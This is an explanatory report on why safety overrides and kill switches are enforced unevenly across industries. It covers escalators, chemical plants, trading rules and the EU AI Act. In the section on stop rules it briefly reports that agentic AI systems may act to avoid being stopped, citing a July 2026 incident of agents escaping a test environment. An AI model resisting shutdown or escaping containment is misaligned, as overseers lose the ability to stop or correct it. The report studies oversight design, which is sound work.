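# Why AI safety overrides are enforced unevenly across industries, and what uniform enforcement would require

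## What a safety override is and what it means to enforce one

A safety override lets a person or an independent safety function overrule, take over from or stop an automated system. Examples include the red button beside an escalator, the steering wheel of a car that drives itself on the motorway, and the sensors and valves that shut down a refinery when the pressure gets too high. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez traces the idea back to nineteenth-century railways and the United States Congress's 1893 requirement that interstate railroads fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed.

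Lawmakers have begun to require overrides for artificial intelligence (AI) too. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in it or stop it. High-risk systems are those subject to the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, and members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Such provisions are still rare. Perez counted binding stop requirements in seven of forty AI governance instruments, and found no stop in about 80 percent of the AI incidents he analysed. Whether an override exists, works and stays switched on depends heavily on the industry, the country and the firm.

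### Three forms of override

In a takeover, a person assumes control and the work continues. In a human stop, a person ends the activity. An automatic safety function is a device or program that intervenes by itself when it detects danger. The popular term "kill switch" covers both human and automatic stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses it for any system that lets an organisation quickly shut down a process it believes is contributing to harm.

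Refineries and chemical plants rely heavily on automatic safety instrumented systems, which consist of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves. When a measured value crosses a threshold, the system brings the plant to a defined condition. These systems are commonly designed to do the same when they lose power or signal, so a broken cable shuts the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected. Some automatic functions can overrule people, as when certified flight-control systems take control of an aircraft away from its crew. Perez uses this example to argue that a stop need not depend on a human. He notes that people lose vigilance when they watch a process that rarely needs them, and that they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong.

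Automatic functions also have a weakness, because they work only if somebody foresaw the danger and installed a sensor for it. In 2004, corroded underground pipework leaked gas into the basement of a Glasgow factory. The building had no gas detection, so no alarm sounded before the explosion. This is why many installations have both an operator who can act earlier and an automatic shutdown as a backup.

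To bypass an override is to switch it off, block it or weaken it, temporarily or permanently, for any reason. A technician who disables a sensor for an hour's repair has bypassed it, and so has an owner who disconnects it for good. Even a short bypass can do great harm at the wrong moment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* includes the rule that workers must not bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting during a startup or shutdown. Outsiders can attempt a bypass too. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

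### Safe states and stop categories

Stopping a machine can itself cause harm. The safe state is the condition a system must reach after a stop to prevent that harm. For an airliner in flight, the safe state is on the ground, so when the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

Machine-safety standards deal with the problem by sorting stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power. The main international standard is IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies it to a robot arm:

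- In a category 0 stop, the power goes off at once. Nothing controls the movement after that, so a heavy part may coast before it comes to rest.
- In a category 1 stop, the robot halts in an orderly way under power, and the power goes off once it is still.
- In a category 2 stop, the robot halts under control and the drives keep their power.

The right stop category for an emergency depends on the machine. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are both acceptable in the event of danger, while category 2 is only for changing the operating mode. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so a false command can start it again. An answer in *How machines stop in emergency situations*, from the trade magazine Control Design, treats the emergency stop as a category 1 stop. This makes sense where the motors also do the braking, because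 cutting their power would lengthen the stop.

An escalator is close to the ideal case for an immediate stop. The hazard is visible, anyone present may press the button, and stopping the steps generally makes riders safer. But an abrupt halt can throw people off balance, so escalators in Washington used a gentler "glide stop" of up to 60 inches for non-emergency stops. For a time, Washington's transit authority did not publicise its emergency buttons because it feared that pranksters would injure riders. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

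A stop button can fail to protect people if they overlook it. In February 2026, an escalator at Davis station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator caught a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, but a single case cannot show that the campaign was the reason.

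Abruptly stopping a chemical plant can be dangerous because the running process helps control material that is under pressure, at high temperature or partway through a reaction. Liquid that slows too suddenly in a pipe produces a sharp rise in pressure called hydraulic shock, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board says can burst pipes and valves and release ammonia from refrigeration systems. Closing a valve can be as dangerous as leaving it open. At a Valero plant, a 20-inch outlet valve failed when an operations team had it about 90 percent closed, because closing it exposed it to roughly 2,100 psi (pounds per square inch) and it was rated for only 275. About 49,000 pounds of hydrogen and hydrocarbons escaped, exploded and burned, and the Board gave the closing of the valve as the probable cause.

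Shutting down is therefore skilled work with a fixed order of steps. *Operating procedures*, a US federal rule on chemical accident prevention in the eCFR, requires plant owners to write down the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and to assign the task to "qualified operators". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a 2010 study of refining that found half of all process safety incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

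A safe state must also last. At First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, workers had shut down a distillation column and believed it was isolated. They had left 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside, and steam leaking through manual valves kept heating it. In October 2002, five weeks after the shutdown, the column exploded and injured three people. A similar failure occurred at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. An engineer had parked a train on a slope with too few hand brakes set, relying on air brakes to help hold it. Firefighters responding to a locomotive fire shut off the engine, following railway instructions, and the air brakes lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, derailed and killed forty-seven people. Regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

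Software raises a similar difficulty. An agentic system is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Halting one leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, and Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of these in turn.

### Four questions for any stop rule

The escalator and the plant differ in more than their machinery, and Perez offers a way to describe the differences. He argues that any rule about stopping must settle what can be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), what evidence justifies stopping it (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts in the decision (epistemic standing). His answers for four kinds of system are roughly as follows.

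| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | Agentic AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | The whole machine, at once | The process, in stages | A train, in coordination with others on the line | Separate parts; halting one may leave the rest running |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Passengers raise an alarm; drivers and controllers respond or act themselves | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
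| On what evidence? | A hazard in plain sight | Readings beyond limits set in advance | Triggers in the rulebook for each role | Largely the firm's own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Certified operators' and officials' | Passengers' and railway staff's | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

The person who recognizes a danger often lacks the authority to stop the process. A refinery worker who first notices a leak, for example, may have no power to shut the unit down. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California addressed that gap by giving every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. Even where authority is clear, people may misread the evidence. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, and the staff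 attributed them to a familiar problem with condensate. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

The effects of stopping an AI system depend heavily on where in the system the stop is applied. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that an intervention can block a single network address or disconnect an entire data centre, and that whoever controls the switch may be neither the AI system's developer nor its owner. Broad interventions do more collateral damage, but a narrow one may miss an agent that has already spread beyond its original environment. Perez adds that an agentic system, unlike an escalator, plant or train, may act to avoid the stop. He cites a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, as evidence that such behaviour now occurs outside the laboratory. He also grants that the experiments behind this concern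 show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

### The four steps of enforcement

Answers to Perez's questions make up the content of a stop rule. Making firms follow the rule takes four further things:

1. **A duty in law.** A statute or regulation requires the override.
2. **A check before use.** Somebody verifies that the override exists and works before the system enters service.
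3. **Checks during use.** Somebody verifies later on that the override still works and that nobody has bypassed it.
4. **A consequence for failure.** The firm faces a fine, a recall, the loss of a licence or an order to stop operating.

Each step covers a gap that the others leave. An inspection before sale cannot catch a bypass that a customer installs a month later. Inspections during use will find it, but they change little if the firm faces no penalty for continuing. Without inspections, penalties tend to come only after an accident, because nobody has looked before then. One severe penalty is a ban on operating, which European law on major chemical hazards requires national authorities to impose on any site whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

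The EU AI Act assigns these steps to different parties, which are officially defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The provider is the firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The market surveillance authority is the public body that checks products on sale or in use and can restrict or recall them. Because software can't be physically returned, a recall under the Act can include disabling a system that deployers already have. The check before use is the conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body demonstrates that the system meets the legal requirements. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, acknowledges delays in the technical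 standards and in the national frameworks for governance and conformity assessment.

A Montana law on AI in critical infrastructure shows how little a duty may achieve on its own. As first introduced, the bill required anyone deploying AI at a critical infrastructure facility to be able to disable the system's control and return control to a human within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement before enactment, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The remaining provision, the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The provision is part of the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which has seven sections, none with a title concerning inspection,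 enforcement or penalties. A power company could put an AI system in charge of its grid, write the policy afterwards and satisfy the section without showing anyone that a person can take back control.

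## How five established industries enforce override rules

Machinery, medical devices, road vehicles, aviation and securities trading all have somebody who checks the override and a penalty for firms that neglect it. The Montana provision has neither. The five industries differ most in who must check the override before use. The maker of a packaging machine can usually check it alone, an aircraft maker needs a government certificate, and a stockbroker can start using new trading software without asking anyone outside the firm.

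### Machinery

European law requires an emergency stop on most machines. The stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not by itself restart the machine. Makers must also fit interlocks on guards that workers often need to reach behind. An interlock stops the dangerous parts when the guard opens and prevents them from starting until it closes. The emergency stop is only a backup to these measures, because it depends on somebody noticing the danger in time.

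These duties come from a 2006 directive and continue in its replacement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). According to the regulation's preamble, newer machines depend less on human operators and can learn to perform new actions. BAuA's *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from the German federal institute for occupational safety, adds that existing law had not covered such machines adequately. The new rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. There is no transition period. According to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the German certification body TÜV NORD, the old directive governs machines placed on the market up to 19 January, and the regulation governs those placed on it from 20 January.

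Manufacturers assess the conformity of most machines themselves. They analyse the risks, apply the relevant technical standards, compile a file of evidence and sign a declaration, and no official has to inspect the machine before it is sold. A European Parliament summary lists six categories for which the regulation requires outside assessment. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in.

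So using AI in a machine does not by itself require an outside assessment. Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot arm that learns how to pick up parts and has a hard-wired emergency stop. If nothing else about the arm puts it on the list, the manufacturer may assess it alone. If the manufacturer adds a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people and halts the arm when one comes near, an outside body must assess that system. This boundary makes sense because an inspector can test a hard-wired stop by pressing it, whereas a learned detector might work for a hundred people and miss one who is crouching. But a learned picking routine could move the arm in a way that no operator can interrupt in time, and the manufacturer may judge that risk for itself. The phrase "self-evolving" also leaves room for dispute about whether it covers a system that stops learning before it is sold.

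The regulation sets some design requirements for such machines, regardless of who assesses them. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. A supervisor must be able to stop a mobile autonomous machine remotely.

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act removed the prospect of a second assessment for makers of AI-enabled machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that legislators moved machinery to a different part of the Act's annex, which exempts it from the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must now write AI requirements into machinery law by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, describes the change as late and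 contentious. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm guide, says the delegated act is expected by 2 August 2028. Until it arrives, the machinery regulation's short passages on learning systems are the main European rules for stopping an AI-enabled machine.

The case for sparing makers a second assessment is cost. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's European association, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in the first year. That is a lobby group's upper figure, and it covers only the cost of duplication. A stronger reason for concern is that a requirement for outside assessment works only if competent assessors exist and are willing to take the work. In 1988 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allowed factories to use presses that start automatically once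 a sensor detects that the worker's hands are clear, provided that an independent body validated the safety system. OSHA found in a review published in 2004 that no organisation had come forward to do this, so factories could not use the method.

Once a machine is in a factory, responsibility shifts largely to the employer, who must maintain and inspect it. Labour inspectors can enforce that duty, and market surveillance authorities can order a dangerous model off the market. Neither is likely to learn of an interlock failure that hurt no one, because machinery law has no general system for reporting such failures. American law relies even more on the employer. OSHA requires employers to guard dangerous machines, and no federal agency approves an ordinary factory machine before it is sold.

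### Medical devices

Regulators require stricter checks on riskier medical devices before they are used. In the EU, manufacturers assess the simplest devices themselves, but riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to do assessments. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts the reviews. Manufacturers bring many moderate-risk devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices generally need approval based on evidence of their own safety and effectiveness.

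A stop button is often the wrong override for a medical device, since a patient may depend on the treatment. Switching off a ventilator can kill, and an insulin pump that stops unnoticed can make its wearer dangerously ill. Device rules therefore address what happens after the automation stops. FDA guidance from 2023 on closed-loop devices, which adjust treatment automatically based on the patient's readings, recommends that makers plan fallback modes and consider how a clinician will take over. Under European law, devices that deliver energy or substances must prevent or signal a dangerously wrong amount. An infusion pump's alarm and flow limit serve the same purpose as an interlock on a machine.

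American law also treats a person's ability to overrule software as a reason not to review the software before use. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it lets them see why it suggests a treatment, so that they do not have to rely mainly on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Congress thus assumed that a doctor who can disagree with the software will do so when it is wrong. FDA review could test that assumption for a particular product, but exempt software does not go through review.

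In Europe, AI functions in higher-risk medical devices will also be subject to the AI Act's human oversight requirement, but only from 2 August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE complains that device makers, unlike machine makers, will still face overlapping obligations under two laws, although the Commission had proposed a way to avoid this in December 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the final text allows implementing acts to limit the AI Act's application where device law already has similar requirements. A company that sells one AI-guided arm to factories and another to hospitals will still have to follow machinery law for the first, and both device law and the AI Act for the second.

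Medical device makers have stricter reporting duties than machine makers. In the EU, they must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died and 2 if the incident seriously threatens public health. American makers generally have 30 days, but only 5 working days when they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. For example, a maker may have to report the failure of a pump's automatic cut-off even if a nurse noticed in time. The FDA can issue a warning, go to court or order a recall, though firms usually start recalls themselves.

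### Road vehicles

A car maker needs government approval, known as type approval, to sell a new model in Europe or Japan, while in the United States it certifies the model itself. For type approval, an authority has a representative vehicle tested against technical regulations set under a United Nations agreement, then checks that the factory can keep making cars that match it. Other countries in the agreement recognise the result. Under the American system, which dates from 1966, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys and tests some of them. NHTSA can also order a recall for a dangerous defect, even if it breaches no particular standard.

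UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated driving systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. The driver must be able to take over by steering or braking. When the system reaches its limits, it must signal the driver to take over and allow at least ten seconds for a response before bringing the car to a controlled stop. The car must also record each time the system is switched on, switched off or overridden. An approval authority examines all this before the first sale. An amendment raised the original speed limit for these systems from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour. In 2022 the EU added approval rules for fully automated vehicles, initially only for small production runs, and UN negotiators have since worked on a regulation for automated driving in general.

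As of 2025 the United States had no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive or how it must hand back control. NHTSA relied on its power to act on defects and on crash reports, which it had required since 2021 from companies testing or selling such systems. By December 2023, customers had driven Teslas with Autopilot for years. That month Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, which requires an attentive driver, might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla changed the software remotely, but four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were adequate, partly because crashes had continued.

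In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi's automated stopping procedure failed after a crash in San Francisco. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over might have been the safe response in another crash. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. California's permit system let the state stop the service quickly, so American regulation is less permissive in practice than it would be under the federal rules alone.

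Supporters of self-certification can fairly argue that approval tests cover a limited set of situations and that software may change within a month of approval. American regulators have broad power to order recalls, and penalties for a related series of violations can exceed $100 million. But a recall depends on someone detecting the defect, often through injuries. The UN approach at least requires a maker to demonstrate the handover to a driver before the system is used on public roads. European authorities can also order recalls, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

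### Aviation

Aircraft regulators examine whether pilots can overrule the automation and what happens when they do. US rules for airliners require a control for quickly disconnecting the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel, or an equivalent. The aircraft must warn the crew by sight and sound when the autopilot disconnects. Overpowering the autopilot by pulling on the controls must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must also assess what happens if the autopilot fails to disconnect on command. More generally, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and regulators expect catastrophic failures of any kind to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

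Before an airliner can enter service, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify its design. The FAA authorises manufacturers' employees to make many of the compliance findings on its behalf, so certification is partly self-assessment, and its independence depends on those employees. The FAA delegated findings in this way for the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

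Aviation has unusually tight controls on flying with faulty safety equipment. An airline may fly with certain items out of order only if they appear on an approved minimum equipment list, which sets conditions for each item and usually a repair deadline of three days, ten days or longer. An engineer who finds a faulty warning system can look up whether the aircraft may leave. If it may not, a supervisor who sends it out anyway breaks a written rule. Regulators seldom give factory managers a similar list for faulty interlocks.

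Airlines and their staff must also report safety problems before they cause an accident. Under EU law, pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers have 72 hours to report listed safety occurrences, including many that harm nobody. The law protects them from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for gross negligence. Bodies independent of the regulator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, investigate accidents. The Board cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, but it can criticise anyone involved, including the FAA, and publish recommendations that the FAA must answer. The FAA can order repairs, suspend an airline's certificate or ground a fleet.

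### Securities trading

In securities trading, overrides have to act on software that can place thousands of orders while a person reads a warning. Regulators have left checking software before use almost entirely to the firms and concentrated on controls that apply to every order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its main rule, Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. The SEC estimates that there are about 500 of them, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*.

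The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is outside set bounds, or if it looks like a duplicate. In this report's terms, these controls are automatic safety functions. The broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own trading limit. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and document the review.

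The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) then requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has carried out the review. The firm keeps the certificate in its records, and examiners can ask for it. None of the four product regimes requires the head of the firm to certify its overrides every year. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the signature. The SEC estimates in the PolicyRisk summary add up to about 160 hours of staff time and $20,500 for hardware and software per firm each year, or roughly $92,000 in all at the SEC's assumed hourly cost.

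#### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented case of the market access rule in operation is the failure of Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), documents the case, though Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

Knight's automated router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 the firm began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused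 a flag (a setting in each order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed the eighth server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

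Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails with the message that Power Peg was disabled, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart, and the screen fell behind when volumes were high.

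Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. According to a footnote in the order, Knight automatically shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but it had no similar control on the router.

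The yearly certificate did not help either. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required certification that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls were compliant. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Correct wording would probably have changed nothing, because the main weakness was in the reviews behind the certificate. Staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After the use of leftover test data cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, the firm fixed that problem but did not look for others.

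Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty, a censure and a review by an independent consultant, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty came more than fourteen months after the event and equalled about 2.6 percent of the trading loss. The loss did more damage, bringing Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. A group of investors rescued the firm, and it later merged with the trading company Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. A firm that stands to lose everything in an hour has a strong reason to install a stop, but Knight did not see that it needed one, which the rule's yearly review was supposed to reveal.

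#### The European kill function

The American rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk. The SEC faulted Knight under that standard for lacking a way to halt the router, though the rule does not mention a kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. A firm's compliance staff must at all times be in contact with someone who has access to it.

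When a firm asked whether it needed a single button to withdraw all its orders, the EU's securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that it could use several systems and procedures, provided that a single decision could withdraw all the orders at once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to operate their own kill function, which they use, for example, when a member cannot delete its orders or when an authority has started a suspension.

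Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because completed trades stay on the books and a faulty router will send new orders to replace the cancelled ones. The European regulation also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market. They must limit how many times a strategy can repeat, after which the system switches off until a designated employee turns it on again. Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and someone independent of the trader must also monitor the trading. Each year the firm tests its systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months and writes a report on its own compliance. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, check the report, and senior management approves it.

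Firms still run all of these checks internally, and outside supervisors have found them uneven. After Nordic share prices crashed suddenly in 2022, ESMA and national authorities examined how firms controlled their orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built in the required controls but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader must not be able to override, from soft blocks, which are warnings the trader can dismiss. ESMA considers splitting a blocked order into smaller pieces to get it through to be overriding a hard block. The guidance is not binding. ESMA also notes that the AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so these financial rules govern it almost entirely.

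An American case suggests how long a weak soft block can go uncorrected. According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, a broker had no system for recording and reviewing its traders' overrides of soft blocks. It had also set one volume limit at 500 percent of a stock's average daily volume, which it later cut to 30 percent. Its predecessor had settled with four regulators over the same weaknesses in September 2023 and told them it had fixed the problems or was doing so, but it had not fixed them. The exchange fined the firm $85,000, part of a $225,000 total that included a related case. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, which gives matching details, identifies the firm as TD Securities and reports that the supervision was missing until July 2025. The $85,000 fine was less than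 the roughly $92,000 a year that the SEC estimates an average firm spends on complying with the rule.

Exchanges themselves face stricter reporting duties. The SEC (2024) fined the owner of the New York Stock Exchange $10 million because its subsidiaries reported a computer intrusion late. In March 2026 the exchange agreed to pay another $9 million over opening auctions that failed to run one morning in January 2023 (Bloomberg Government, *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil*, 2026). The SEC found that the exchange had no written procedures for checking that the auctions had taken place. The exchange has since tightened its controls on staff who override failed system checks, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits NYSE with $9M penalty over 2023 opening auction failure*.

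### Which differences follow the hazard

Perez argues that the rules for stopping grow more elaborate when hazards are harder to recognise, stopping is more dangerous, effects spread further and fewer people know how to intervene. Several differences between the five industries fit that account. Airliners need costly certification partly because a crew cannot switch off and wait for help. Medical devices need fallback modes because patients depend on them. Trading needs automatic blocks because people react too slowly. It can tolerate a lighter check before use because money is replaceable and exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades; more than 4,000 were cancelled after the 2023 auction failure. A conventional factory machine is usually safe to stop and its hazards are familiar, so letting the maker assess it is defensible.

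Other differences between industries have little to do with hazard. A car that hands control back to its driver is as dangerous in the United States as in Germany, but only Germany has an authority that approves the handover. Cars kill far more people than airliners do, yet aviation has the stronger system for learning from near misses. An interlock that fails without injuring anyone is as informative as a faulty aircraft warning, but most factories don't report such failures to a regulator. Chief executives of brokers must sign off annually because the SEC chose to require it, though the requirement would make as much sense for makers of surgical robots.

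Practical reasons explain some of these differences. Few companies make airliners and a great many make machines, so approving every machine would require far more assessors. That is a reason to reserve outside assessment for the most dangerous cases, but a weaker reason to leave failures unreported, since a report takes much less work than an assessment. The number of manufacturers also doesn't explain why European legislators moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements in 2026 and left medical devices in. Medical devices may well deserve the stricter treatment, but both sides of the debate over the change argued largely about duplicate paperwork.

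| Industry | Who checks before use | Who checks during use | What must be reported | What sanction can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery (EU) | Usually the maker; an outside body for six categories | Employer, labour inspectors, market surveillance authorities | Dangerous products and serious workplace accidents; no general duty for harmless stop failures | Fines, sales ban, withdrawal or recall |
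| Medical devices (EU and US) | Maker for the simplest; notified body or FDA for most riskier ones | Maker and regulators | Serious incidents; in the US also malfunctions likely to cause serious harm if repeated | Recall, loss of certificate or approval, court action |
| Road vehicles (UN type approval, as in the EU) | Approval authority | Maker, approval and market surveillance authorities | Serious safety risks and non-compliance | Recall, loss of approval, fines |
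| Road vehicles (US) | Maker | NHTSA, by testing and investigating | Safety defects and specified automated-driving crashes | Recall and fines; states may suspend driverless permits |
| Aviation | Aviation authority, with some work delegated to the maker | Airline and aviation authority; independent investigators after accidents | Accidents and many listed occurrences without harm | Repair orders, fines, suspended certificates, grounding |
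| Securities trading | The firm | The firm, with a yearly review; regulators and exchanges by examination | Major computer incidents in the EU; in the US, system failures and intrusions at exchanges, but not every broker's control failure | Fines, censure, suspension from trading |

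## What AI laws say about stopping a system

Legislators wrote the rules for machines, medical devices, cars, aircraft and share trading one industry at a time. A horizontal law instead applies the same duties in all industries, and the EU AI Act is the leading example for AI. It requires a way to stop a high-risk system, whether the system ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. But it relies on private firms to stop the systems, and most of the related duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

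### From the stop button to the recall

Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider has to build this function in, cover it in the technical documentation and explain it in the instructions for use.

Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system reaches one. The maker of a robot arm can use the stop categories in machine-safety standards. The provider of software that decides benefit claims has no such list, so it must decide for itself whether a stop freezes unfinished claims, passes them to a caseworker or lets payments already approved go out.

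The deployer is responsible for stopping a system in use. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

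This duty depends on the provider, because the provider writes the instructions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines them as information for the deployer about the system's intended purpose and proper use. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the instructions require a monthly check of how many rankings its recruiters overturned. The employer can follow the instructions faithfully and never notice that the software marks down older applicants.

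A complaint or a news report could still give the employer a reason to suspend, since Article 26 does not limit the source of that reason. But the Act gives deployers no independent means of finding such risks, and few of them could inspect a model. It makes sense to let the provider write the instructions because it usually knows best how its system fails, but it also loses business when customers switch the system off.

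If a provider has reason to consider that its system breaches the Act, Article 20 separately requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and to inform the firms that distribute and use it.

Articles 79 to 83 cover the role of public authorities. The European Commission's *Article 79* describes the main procedure. A market surveillance authority evaluates a system that presents a risk. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it and sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority can itself ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly classed as not high-risk, and Article 81 extends a justified national measure to the other member states.

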